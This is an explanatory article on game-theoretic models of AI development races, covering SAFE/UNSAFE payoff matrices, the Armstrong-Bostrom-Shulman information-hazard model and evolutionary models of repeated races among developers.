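# Baseline strategic models of AI racing, and what they add before incentives are studied

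## What a baseline race model is and why it comes before incentives

An AI race is a competition among companies, laboratories or governments to be the first to build some powerful AI system. The competitors expect the winner's prize to be much larger than anything left for the others. That prize might be a market, a military lead or, in the most ambitious version, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a broad range of intellectual work. Precautions such as testing and ethical review require time and money, so a team that takes them may lose to a team that doesn't. A race can therefore push every team to be less careful than they would all prefer.

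A baseline race model describes the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically, before anyone adds the incentive mechanism under study. An incentive mechanism is a reward, sanction, agreement or rule, such as a fine, subsidy or treaty, that someone adds to change what the teams choose. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work and on newer models of AI competition, which add a danger that grows when teams hurry.

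### A race between two teams

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result. Here, each player is a team. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, and a payoff is a number that measures how well the player does once everyone has chosen. In the simplest race, a team has two options. SAFE means slower development with precautions, and UNSAFE means faster development without them.

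Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), present a two-team model that shows the problem with only the prize included. The race is W steps long, and the winner's prize is B. A SAFE team moves one step per round, while an UNSAFE team moves s steps, where s is the speed advantage (1.5 in this example). The disaster risk p_r is the chance that a team that never takes precautions loses its winnings (0.6 in this example).

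Two SAFE teams finish together after W rounds and get B/2 each, or B/(2W) per round, which serves as the unit of payoff here. An UNSAFE team facing a SAFE one wins the whole prize in W/1.5 rounds, or 3 units per round, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 1.2 per round. The SAFE team gets nothing. Two UNSAFE teams finish together and split the prize, so each gets 1.5 per round before accounting for the risk and 0.6 after.

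| Payoff to a team per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | 1 | 0 |
| Team plays UNSAFE | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A team does better by choosing UNSAFE whether its rival is SAFE (1.2 instead of 1) or UNSAFE (0.6 instead of 0). So both teams skip precautions and get 0.6, although each would have got 1 if both had been careful. That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Two SAFE teams are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 0.2 by switching.

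The conclusion depends on the disaster risk. At a risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE teams get 1.2 each, more than two SAFE teams do, and the choice that is best for each team is also best for both. At a risk of 0.9, an UNSAFE team earns only 0.3 against a SAFE rival, so two SAFE teams have no reason to change. Two UNSAFE teams have no reason to change either, because each gets 0.15 and would get nothing by switching to SAFE alone. The race then has two equilibria, and both teams do better in the SAFE one.

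### The 2019 agenda

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, computer scientists in Middlesbrough, Lisbon and Brussels, presented their paper at a conference on AI ethics in Honolulu in January 2019. It describes planned work and gives a few preliminary results. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded the project. Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that Elon Musk had donated $2 million for ten grants and that Han's project received $224,747. The project ran from November 2018 to July 2021, according to Teesside University, which led it.

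The agenda has three directions. One is to build baseline models. Another is to study peer incentives, with which teams reward or punish each other, for instance by refusing to share knowledge with a team that ignores safety. The remaining direction concerns institutional incentives, which a body with its own budget hands out, and how these combine with the peer kind. For the baseline the three researchers posed four questions:

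- Which strategies emerge in the race?
- How does the number of competing teams change the outcome, and in particular the chance of preventing disaster?
- What difference does the teams' perception of the risk make?
- What happens when some teams are more capable than others?

Han and colleagues proposed using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do better. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams chose their level of safety once. Han and colleagues wanted to study how teams adapt over many rounds, first in pairs and then in larger groups.

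The researchers listed several other factors that might matter. They expected openness to have both good and bad effects. Sharing safety methods probably helps, while sharing source code or revealing capabilities could intensify the competition, though it might also stop a small group from monopolising the benefits. Teams also make honest mistakes. A rival who mistakes a slip in a safety procedure for a deliberate violation may retaliate for a long time, so the researchers planned to include apology and forgiveness. Teams sell intermediate products, and because they move at different speeds, they collect that income at different times. A team may therefore have to decide whether to wait and see what its rival does or to move at once with less information. The final prize may go entirely to the winner. Precaution is also a matter of degree, so SAFE and UNSAFE would later become the two ends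 of a scale.

Researchers had already built many models of climate change and nuclear war, but an AI race differs from both. In the climate games, nobody wants to contribute to a shared target, and everyone suffers if the group misses it. An AI race offers the winner a large advantage over the others, and Han and colleagues regarded its risk as "more individualised" because the team that ignores safety is the one whose product is likely to fail. Following Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they also contrasted AI with nuclear arms, since the builder of a powerful AI system may be in direct danger from it, while a nuclear power is generally in no direct danger from its own arsenal.

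The contrast with climate is the weaker of the two. The same paper describes an AI disaster as one in which all teams lose the race, which is a collective risk, but in its worked model a disaster takes away only the winner's winnings. Several models from 2026 instead give all the racers a common hazard, including one by Fudenberg and Koh that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises. Whether the risk falls on the careless team or on everyone is an assumption that a modeller has to choose deliberately.

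### The case for building the baseline first

The effect of an incentive is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. In the two-team race, a fine of 1.5 per round on UNSAFE teams is big enough to make SAFE the better choice at each of the three levels of risk, whatever the rival does. Both teams therefore choose SAFE, and each ends up with a payoff of 1 and neither pays the fine.

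| Disaster risk | Each team's payoff without the fine | With the fine | Effect of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 (both UNSAFE) | 1 (both SAFE) | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (both UNSAFE) | 1 (both SAFE) | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 (both SAFE) or 0.15 (both UNSAFE) | 1 (both SAFE) | 0 or +0.85 |

The same fine therefore does harm in one race, good in another and nothing in the third. The outcomes with the fine are identical in all three, so only the column without it shows how the races differ. The harm in the top row is harm to the teams, and a disaster that also hurt bystanders would change the calculation. The full evolutionary model, which appeared later in 2019, has three zones that correspond roughly to these rows. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) presented it in *To regulate or not*, where they warned that "blindly imposing regulations may not have the anticipated effect".

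For many policies, researchers can find out what happens without the policy by comparing a place that has the rule with one that lacks it, or the years before the rule with the years after. They could not do this for AI in 2019. Han and colleagues pointed out that data describing the race were hard to get, and they invoked the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology's effects are difficult to predict until it is highly developed and widely adopted. So they built a model to stand in for the observations.

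This argument supports a little less than it may seem to, because a model without data cannot show what the baseline is. It can show which facts determine the baseline, here the disaster risk and the speed advantage, and what follows from each combination of the two. *To regulate or not* ends with roughly this conclusion and a call to clarify how soon the prize is within reach and how risky it is to skip precautions.

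A baseline can also narrow the choice of incentive. In ordinary repeated games, conditional cooperation (be careful first, then copy what the other player did last) often keeps everyone cooperating without outside help. In the agenda's preliminary results, it failed when the prize was large, because a team that starts out careful has already fallen behind. The three researchers concluded that measures would have to act on the speed of development. They planned to add incentives in stages too, beginning with one type of peer incentive at a time and setting up a costly institution only where peer pressure fell short. As planned, the group published its baseline first, in 2019, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) added rewards and punishments as "the next step".

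### Two objections

No real race is free of incentives. Han and colleagues mention teams that cannot recruit after getting a bad reputation, and they count the opinions of the public, employees and customers as possible incentives. Even their baseline contains a sanction. An UNSAFE team is found out with detection probability p_fo, and it then earns nothing in that round. *To regulate or not* describes this as "a simple form of regulation".

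A baseline only has to leave out the mechanism under study, so the objection that it doesn't show a race without any outside restraints isn't fatal. Existing losses of reputation, for example, can stay in the payoffs when the study is about a new fine, but not when it is about reputation itself. If the modeller forgets pressures that already restrain the teams, however, the baseline will look more reckless than the real race, and the modeller will credit the new fine with caution that was already there.

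The other objection is that modeling a race presupposes one and may encourage it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would foster collaboration instead. The think tank CNAS (2019) promoted a *Foreign Affairs* essay that argued more sharply that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

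The objection that these models presuppose a race is partly right. The modeller assumes a prize for coming first, so no result can show that such a prize exists, and the 2019 agenda took it as observed that an "AI bidding war" was under way. But the models don't always imply that teams should race. In the example, it is an equilibrium for both teams to be careful when the risk is 0.9, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-player model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

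The charge of encouragement is harder to settle. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how officials and AI companies turn the story of an AI race into an argument against safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that the largest Silicon Valley companies have promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. This is evidence about lobbying and speeches, but it doesn't show that game-theoretic models had any part in them.

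The models can be used to work out when such talk would matter. At a risk of 0.6, a team does better by being UNSAFE whatever it believes about its rival, so rhetoric changes nothing. At 0.9, a team does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, so persuading both teams that the other is racing is enough to move them from the good equilibrium, where both are careful, to the bad one, where both are reckless. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, a July 2019 draft by Han, Pereira and colleagues, raises the related worry that advertising AGI as about to arrive might speed up the race and reduce precautions. The later version leaves the effects of rhetoric to future work that would build on the base model.

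### What validation can check

Validation means checking a model against evidence not used to build it. Choosing s and p_r to fit known facts is calibration, which is useful but does not test the model. A race model has three things to validate.

The model's assumptions set the rules of the race, including whether skipping precautions makes a team faster, by how much, and whether the winner takes everything. Even a small change to these rules can change the outcome. In the two-team example, a SAFE team gets nothing even if its UNSAFE rival wins and then suffers a disaster. Suppose instead that a team that survives its rival's disaster collects the prize. At a risk of 0.6, a team facing an UNSAFE rival then expects 1.2 if it is SAFE and only 0.96 if it is UNSAFE. The equilibrium in which both teams are UNSAFE disappears, leaving equilibria in which one team is SAFE and the other UNSAFE.

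The behavioural mechanism is how players choose under the rules, whether by calculating, by copying whoever does well, or in some other way. Experiments can test this mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a two-player race and found that a rival's last move predicted unsafe choices better than the size of the risk did. This is evidence about how people behave under those rules, but it cannot show that AI companies face the same rules.

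The outcomes are the model's predictions, such as how many teams cut corners. A match with observed outcomes is limited evidence for the model, because the same outcome can occur at different levels of risk. The example predicts that both teams will choose UNSAFE at a risk of 0.6, and it allows the same result at 0.9. At 0.9, a mutual promise to be careful would hold without enforcement, since neither team gains by breaking it. At 0.6, each team would gain by breaking the promise, so it would need a penalty. Someone who saw only that both teams were UNSAFE could not tell whether a promise would be enough or a penalty was also needed.

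The 2019 agenda contains no plan to test its models against real competition at any of these levels, though it promises "actionable policies" and cites laboratory experiments on punishment and reward in general. The models were to be "used and perfected in discussions with stakeholders as well as policy makers", who might well correct a bad assumption but could hardly confirm a predicted outcome. When the grant was announced, Han told the Future of Life Institute that the project was a chance to "validate our prior results" on commitments and trust. Those results came largely from earlier models. The project's description, in the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), mentions only further analytic and simulated modelling. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han still described the direct empirical evidence as limited.

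## One-shot models: how much safety a team gives up to win

In a one-shot model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race is then settled. Later work on AI races usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. A team in this model can choose SAFE, UNSAFE or any level of precaution in between, so the model shows how much safety a team gives up to win and how likely a disaster becomes as a result.

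Each of n teams has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

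A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is what a team loses when a rival wins instead, divided by what it would lose in a disaster. Teams that dread a disaster more therefore have a lower e, even if they are no friendlier to each other.

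The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the capabilities of two teams differ by more than 1 in 81% of cases, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, dropping them can nearly always change the winner.

### Three levels of knowledge

How much safety survives depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases.

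In the no-information case, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the situation of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led there. All teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning adds esε/µ to its expected payoff. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at the equilibrium, s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

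In the private-information case, a team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. If more capable teams end up with higher scores, it wins when all the others are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

s(x) · e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s(x) = x/K, with K short for e(n − 1) + 1, and a team whose capability exceeds K chooses full safety. So the weak teams gamble and the strong ones can afford to be careful.

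In the public-information case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆. Winning that way is worth about s − ∆ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, or full safety if ∆ is larger than e. The leader always wins, but when ∆ is below e, a smaller gap makes it choose less safety.

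The total disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all the winners the random draw can produce.

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Public | ∆/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

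In the entry for the private case with µ below K, the numerator is nµ, although the formula in the 2013 report can be read as µⁿ. The winner is the most capable of n teams, and the highest of n random draws between 0 and µ averages nµ/(n + 1). Dividing by K gives the winner's average safety, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a numerator of µⁿ would make the risk −0.07, which is impossible.

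The next table gives the disaster risk at µ = 2, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Less enmity means less risk, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) later built on the model to study a pledge to give away extreme profits, which works like a cut in enmity. The value of µ, however, depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues could only suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little.

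### Why knowing more can be worse

Surprisingly, risk rises from left to right in the table. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads.

When two teams with e = 1 don't know either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and the extra chance it would gain by cutting them isn't worth the danger. Once each team learns its own capability, weaker teams start to cut corners, but this only does damage if they win, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, and two strong teams can be just as close as two weak ones.

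This also explains why the difference grows with µ. As µ rises, the chance that all n teams are weak falls as 1/µⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close falls only as 1/µ. At µ = 10, two teams with e = 1 have a disaster risk of 0.013 under private information and 0.097 under public information.

Public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 under private information and 0.67 under public, because a leader who can see that it is comfortably ahead can use the lead for safety. At maximum enmity the two formulas give the same risk for any µ up to 1, and with five teams they still nearly agree at µ = 2 (0.667 against 0.672). The no-information case is always at least as safe as the other two, but this is hard to use as advice because a team can't forget what it knows about itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that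 teams share knowledge of their capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret otherwise, but they added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, both under public information and under no information, unless in the latter case µ is high enough for every team to be fully safe anyway. Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk. More teams make a team of any given capability less careful, but they also make a weak winner less likely, and the second effect is stronger when µ is large. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.013 to 0.005 under private information but raises it from 0.10 to 0.22 under public information. Armstrong and colleagues still preferred merging teams to splitting them. Splitting would help only in very specific situations,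 and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

### How decisive is a small lead?

All of this rests on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. The assumption matters a great deal in the public case, because a runner-up who is only slightly behind can win by being slightly more reckless.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, called this assumption extreme. The finished version, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, came out in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It covers two competitors and makes winning partly a matter of luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first competitor wins with probability

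e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners achieves more in them. Competitors who learn about each other can find that they are far apart, which makes both more careful, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. In a decisive race the second effect is larger, so public information is more dangerous than private information. As luck becomes more important, two competitors who know they are close no longer gain much from recklessness, and their safety rises quickly. Under private information it rises more slowly, because a weak competitor never finds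 out whether it is hopelessly behind and keeps taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, in which private information is riskier when m is below 6 and public information is riskier when m is above 6.

In that example, the hazard is also negligible when m is infinite. The 2013 formulas put the risk at 0.49 under both private and public information, because the two are almost equally dangerous at µ = 1.44. At µ = 2, the risk is 0.30 under private information and 0.38 under public. (The article's own condition for a very decisive race would put the crossover at µ = 2.8, which doesn't agree with the 2013 formulas.) So the claim that openness about capabilities is dangerous needs both a decisive race and a fairly large µ. It is still true, as the 2013 paper found, that competitors who don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as those who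 do.

The 2022 draft suggests that the race to build advanced AI would be decisive, with a high m, if developers could build it by scaling up known methods with more computing power, since whoever had the most would probably win. If nobody knew which algorithms would work, m would be low. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is hard to quantify, and propose estimating it from how certain the competitors say they are about the remaining steps. A government can learn from the model that it needs to know m, but until m is measured, it can't use the model to decide whether to encourage openness.

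They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The winner's safety level now counts for a share γ of overall safety, and the loser's counts for the rest. In the no-information example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the disaster risk was 0 when only the winner's safety counted. If both teams count equally (γ = 0.5), each picks a safety level of 0.5 and the risk rises to 0.5. A team's precautions still slow it down just as much, but half of their benefit now depends on the other team winning, and at e = 1 the team places no value on that half. This is an ordinary public-goods problem. It is the more worrying of the two changes to the 2013 model because a losing laboratory may well have a dangerous system of its own.

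In all these versions the modeller decides who knows what, but real developers choose what to reveal, and sometimes they have good reason to reveal something dangerous. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only after finding verifiable evidence of it. A competitor also learns from the warning that the laboratory has made progress, and may speed up. If the laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower chance of a shared accident, it will warn voluntarily only when doing so reduces that chance after accounting for the competitor's response. But if it is rewarded for reporting, it may warn for the money even when the competitor's response does more harm than the warning does good.

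### Who enters the race

The number of teams is a given in these models, and it matters to the result. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked which teams would take part at all. They used an all-pay contest, in which everybody pays to compete and only the winner gets a prize, here worth 1. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i wins with probability

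pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the highest chance of winning that the team's technology could give it, and bᵢ is the difficulty of the research. If bᵢ is above zero, a team can fail even without competitors. Each unit of investment costs cᵢ (c is a cost here, not a capability). Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team maximizes its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. It breaks even when the two teams' total investment reaches aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ, which they call its competition coefficient, ρᵢ. The team keeps investing while the total is below ρᵢ and stays out if the total is above it.

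Suppose the stronger team has a = 0.8 and the weaker one has a = 0.6, while both have b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Their coefficients are 1.4 and 1.0. The stronger team invests 1.4, and the weaker team invests nothing because any investment would then lose money. The stronger team wins with probability 0.7, and nobody succeeds with probability 0.3. With more teams, still only those with the highest coefficient invest. If several teams tie for the highest, the model doesn't determine how they divide the investment.

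Naudé and Dimitri took this as mildly good news, since Armstrong and colleagues had found that fewer teams generally means less danger. But the stronger team keeps its rival out by spending everything it expects to win, 0.7 in this example. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, in equilibrium it invests only 0.3, and the weaker team enters with 0.7 and is more likely to win, by 35% to 20%. Whether a race has one serious competitor or two can therefore depend on how much the leader cares about money compared with being first.

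The result also takes each team's technology as fixed. Naudé and Dimitri cited patent applications in machine learning, most of them from Amazon, IBM and Google, as evidence that the field would stay small. OpenAI already existed but wasn't on that list, and Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021. Both are now among the leading developers.

A second prize, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, raises every team's coefficient and so raises investment. Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments offer one because they think it would improve the quality of research and might leave fewer teams able to afford the race. They acknowledge that it would also make AGI, and therefore the need for public control, more likely. The model has no variable for safety, so it can't be used to judge whether the resulting AGI would be safer. It uses investment as a proxy for quality, but a team could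 just as well spend the money on speed.

### What a single choice leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach their equilibrium. Each team reduces its safety a little, the others respond by reducing theirs, and the process repeats. As they acknowledge, their mathematics skips this process and calculates only where it ends. The model therefore can't show how long the process takes, or whether a team would finish the race before it was complete, with more safety still in place than the formulas predict. It also can't show teams learning from experience. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, treats timing as a choice, because a state can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until it has learned how to make it less risky.

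A team that moves only once can't retaliate either. It can't make its own care conditional on its rival's, or respond when the rival breaks a promise. This matters for the information hazard, because a team has to see what its rival is doing before it can respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in a longer game with agreements, information can let states do better by making their behaviour depend on each other's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms adjust their speed continuously. Secrecy that would reduce the danger in a one-shot race could therefore increase it in a repeated one. Newer work can have the same limitation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also uses a one-shot model and lists this first among the assumptions to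 relax.

Finally, AI developers earn money before the race ends. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates a repeated race model that Han and colleagues developed, in which teams share a fixed market income each round in proportion to their speed. An UNSAFE team that moves 1.5 times as fast as its rival gets 60% of that income unless it is caught, so it has a reason to cut corners on safety from the first round, even if the final prize is far off.

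## Evolutionary models of a repeated race

In a repeated race, teams choose between SAFE and UNSAFE in every round, earn money along the way and can respond to a rival's last move. Han and colleagues introduced their model of such a race in the 2019 preprint of *To regulate or not*, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article in 2020 with more careful wording. In the title, "the race for AI supremacy" became "an Idealised AI Race". In the new abstract, Han and colleagues call the race "alleged", though they add that believing in a race can be enough to make it real.

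### The rules of the race

The steps, speeds and prize are the same as in the two-team race in the first section, and teams that finish together still split the prize. A SAFE team now pays a cost c each round for its precautions.

Until the race ends, the teams share a market income of b per round in proportion to their speed. With probability p_fo, customers find out about an UNSAFE team's missing precautions and refuse its products for that round, and its rival gets the whole market unless customers have caught the rival too. This gives the following average income per round:

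| Team's income per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| Team plays UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

When both teams are UNSAFE, each earns b/2 if neither is caught and b if only its rival is caught, for an average of (1 − p_fo²)b/2.

Han and colleagues usually set b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and B at 10,000. With no detection, a SAFE team earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while an UNSAFE team earns 2.4 against a SAFE rival and 2 against an UNSAFE one. Two SAFE teams each spend half their share of the market on precautions, so two UNSAFE teams earn twice as much if no disaster happens.

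The probability that a disaster wipes out a team's earnings is p_r multiplied by the share of rounds in which the team was UNSAFE. At p_r = 0.6, a team that skipped precautions in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing all its earnings.

Each team follows one of three strategies. Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU) never change their behaviour. Conditionally Safe (CS) is a tit-for-tat strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's last move.

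A strategy's payoff is the average a team using it earns per round over the whole race. The calculation is the same as in the first section, but adds market income, so an AU team racing an AS team averages sB/W plus its market income, all multiplied by 1 − p_r.

### How strategies spread

Teams in the 2013 model worked out their best choice in advance. Here they copy each other. A population of Z teams, usually 100, races in pairs, and from time to time one team compares its average payoff f with another team's payoff g. It adopts the other team's strategy with probability

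1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))).

Modellers call this the Fermi rule because physicists use the same formula for the energy of particles. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, a team copies another with probability 0.5, whatever the two teams earn. At β = 0.1, it copies a team that earns 10 more with probability 0.73 and a team that earns 10 less with probability 0.27, so worse strategies can spread by luck.

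Occasionally a team tries a new strategy for no reason. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that the new strategy has either taken over the whole population or died out before the next experiment begins. A takeover is called fixation. Suppose that one team starts to play A while all the others play B, and that later k teams play A, with average payoffs f_A(k) and f_B(k). The number of A teams is then r_k times as likely to fall as to rise, where

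r_k = exp(−β[f_A(k) − f_B(k)]).

The probability that the single A team's strategy eventually takes over is

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_(Z−1)).

If both strategies pay the same, every r is 1 and ρ is 1/Z.

Since one strategy nearly always has the population to itself, the model's history is a series of jumps between all-AS, all-AU and all-CS. The stationary distribution is the share of time that the population spends in each of these states in the long run. With only two strategies, A and B, the time spent in all-A divided by the time spent in all-B equals the chance that A takes over from B divided by the chance that B takes over from A. In a large population, this ratio is roughly

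exp((βZ/2)[Π(A,A) + Π(A,B) − Π(B,A) − Π(B,B)]),

where Π(A,B) is the payoff of A against B. If the expression in square brackets is positive, A is risk-dominant, and the population spends most of its time playing A. In plain words, A does better than B when half the teams play each.

### A near prize: two thresholds and three zones

Han and colleagues call the prize near when B/W is much larger than b. With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so market income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Leaving them out and measuring payoffs in units of B/(2W) gives the two-team race from the first section again, now with letters in place of numbers:

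| Payoff per round | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 0 |
| AU | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Teams do better if all are SAFE than if all are UNSAFE when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For SAFE to be risk-dominant, 1 + 0 must be greater than 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or 3s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

These thresholds separate three zones.

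| Zone | Disaster risk | Risk if s = 1.5 | Best for the teams as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 1 − 1/s | Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Dilemma | Between the thresholds | 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Compliance | Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE |

A rule that enforced SAFE would make the teams better off only in the dilemma zone, as with the fine in the first section. The zone is 2/(3s) wide, so it is widest when skipping precautions makes a team only slightly faster. This is because any lead wins the whole prize. If s is barely above 1, each team still has to be UNSAFE to avoid losing to the other, even though two UNSAFE teams gain almost nothing from their speed.

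The upper threshold differs from the one a search for Nash equilibria would give. At s = 1.5, all teams being SAFE is an equilibrium once p_r exceeds 0.67, because a lone UNSAFE team then earns less than the SAFE teams around it. All teams being UNSAFE is also an equilibrium, and it is the easier one to reach up to p_r = 0.78. At p_r = 0.75, under the settings Han and colleagues use (p_fo = 0.5, β = 0.1 and 100 teams), SAFE teams earn more than UNSAFE teams only if at least 58 of the teams are SAFE.

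Everyone being UNSAFE remains an equilibrium even in the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.9, SAFE has the higher payoff once 16 of the 100 teams are SAFE, but the first few teams to switch are worse off. By the fixation formula, a single SAFE team has about one chance in 1,060 of converting an UNSAFE population, compared with one in 100 if both strategies had equal payoffs. A single UNSAFE team has practically no chance of converting a SAFE population, so in the long run the population is almost always SAFE. But if the population starts UNSAFE, about a thousand teams may try SAFE and fail to convert the others before one succeeds. An industry in the compliance zone could therefore stay UNSAFE for a very long time. A temporary push to make the first 16 teams SAFE would be very valuable, although Han and colleagues count regulation in this zone as having no effect.

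The long run is also hard to interpret for a race that happens only once. Teams copy strategies based on whole-race payoffs, so a race must finish before anyone can learn from it. This fits a series of races in different fields better than a single race to AGI. Han and colleagues define the prize as supremacy in one domain, and they acknowledge that AGI would require solutions to several problems, each perhaps with its own race and time scale.

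### Detection that doesn't touch the prize

Neither threshold contains p_fo, so with a near prize it makes no difference whether customers never catch an UNSAFE team or catch it every time. A team that gets caught loses one round of market income but keeps its speed, position and chance of winning the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the team loses its income for many rounds afterwards, and with a near prize the results were exactly the same.

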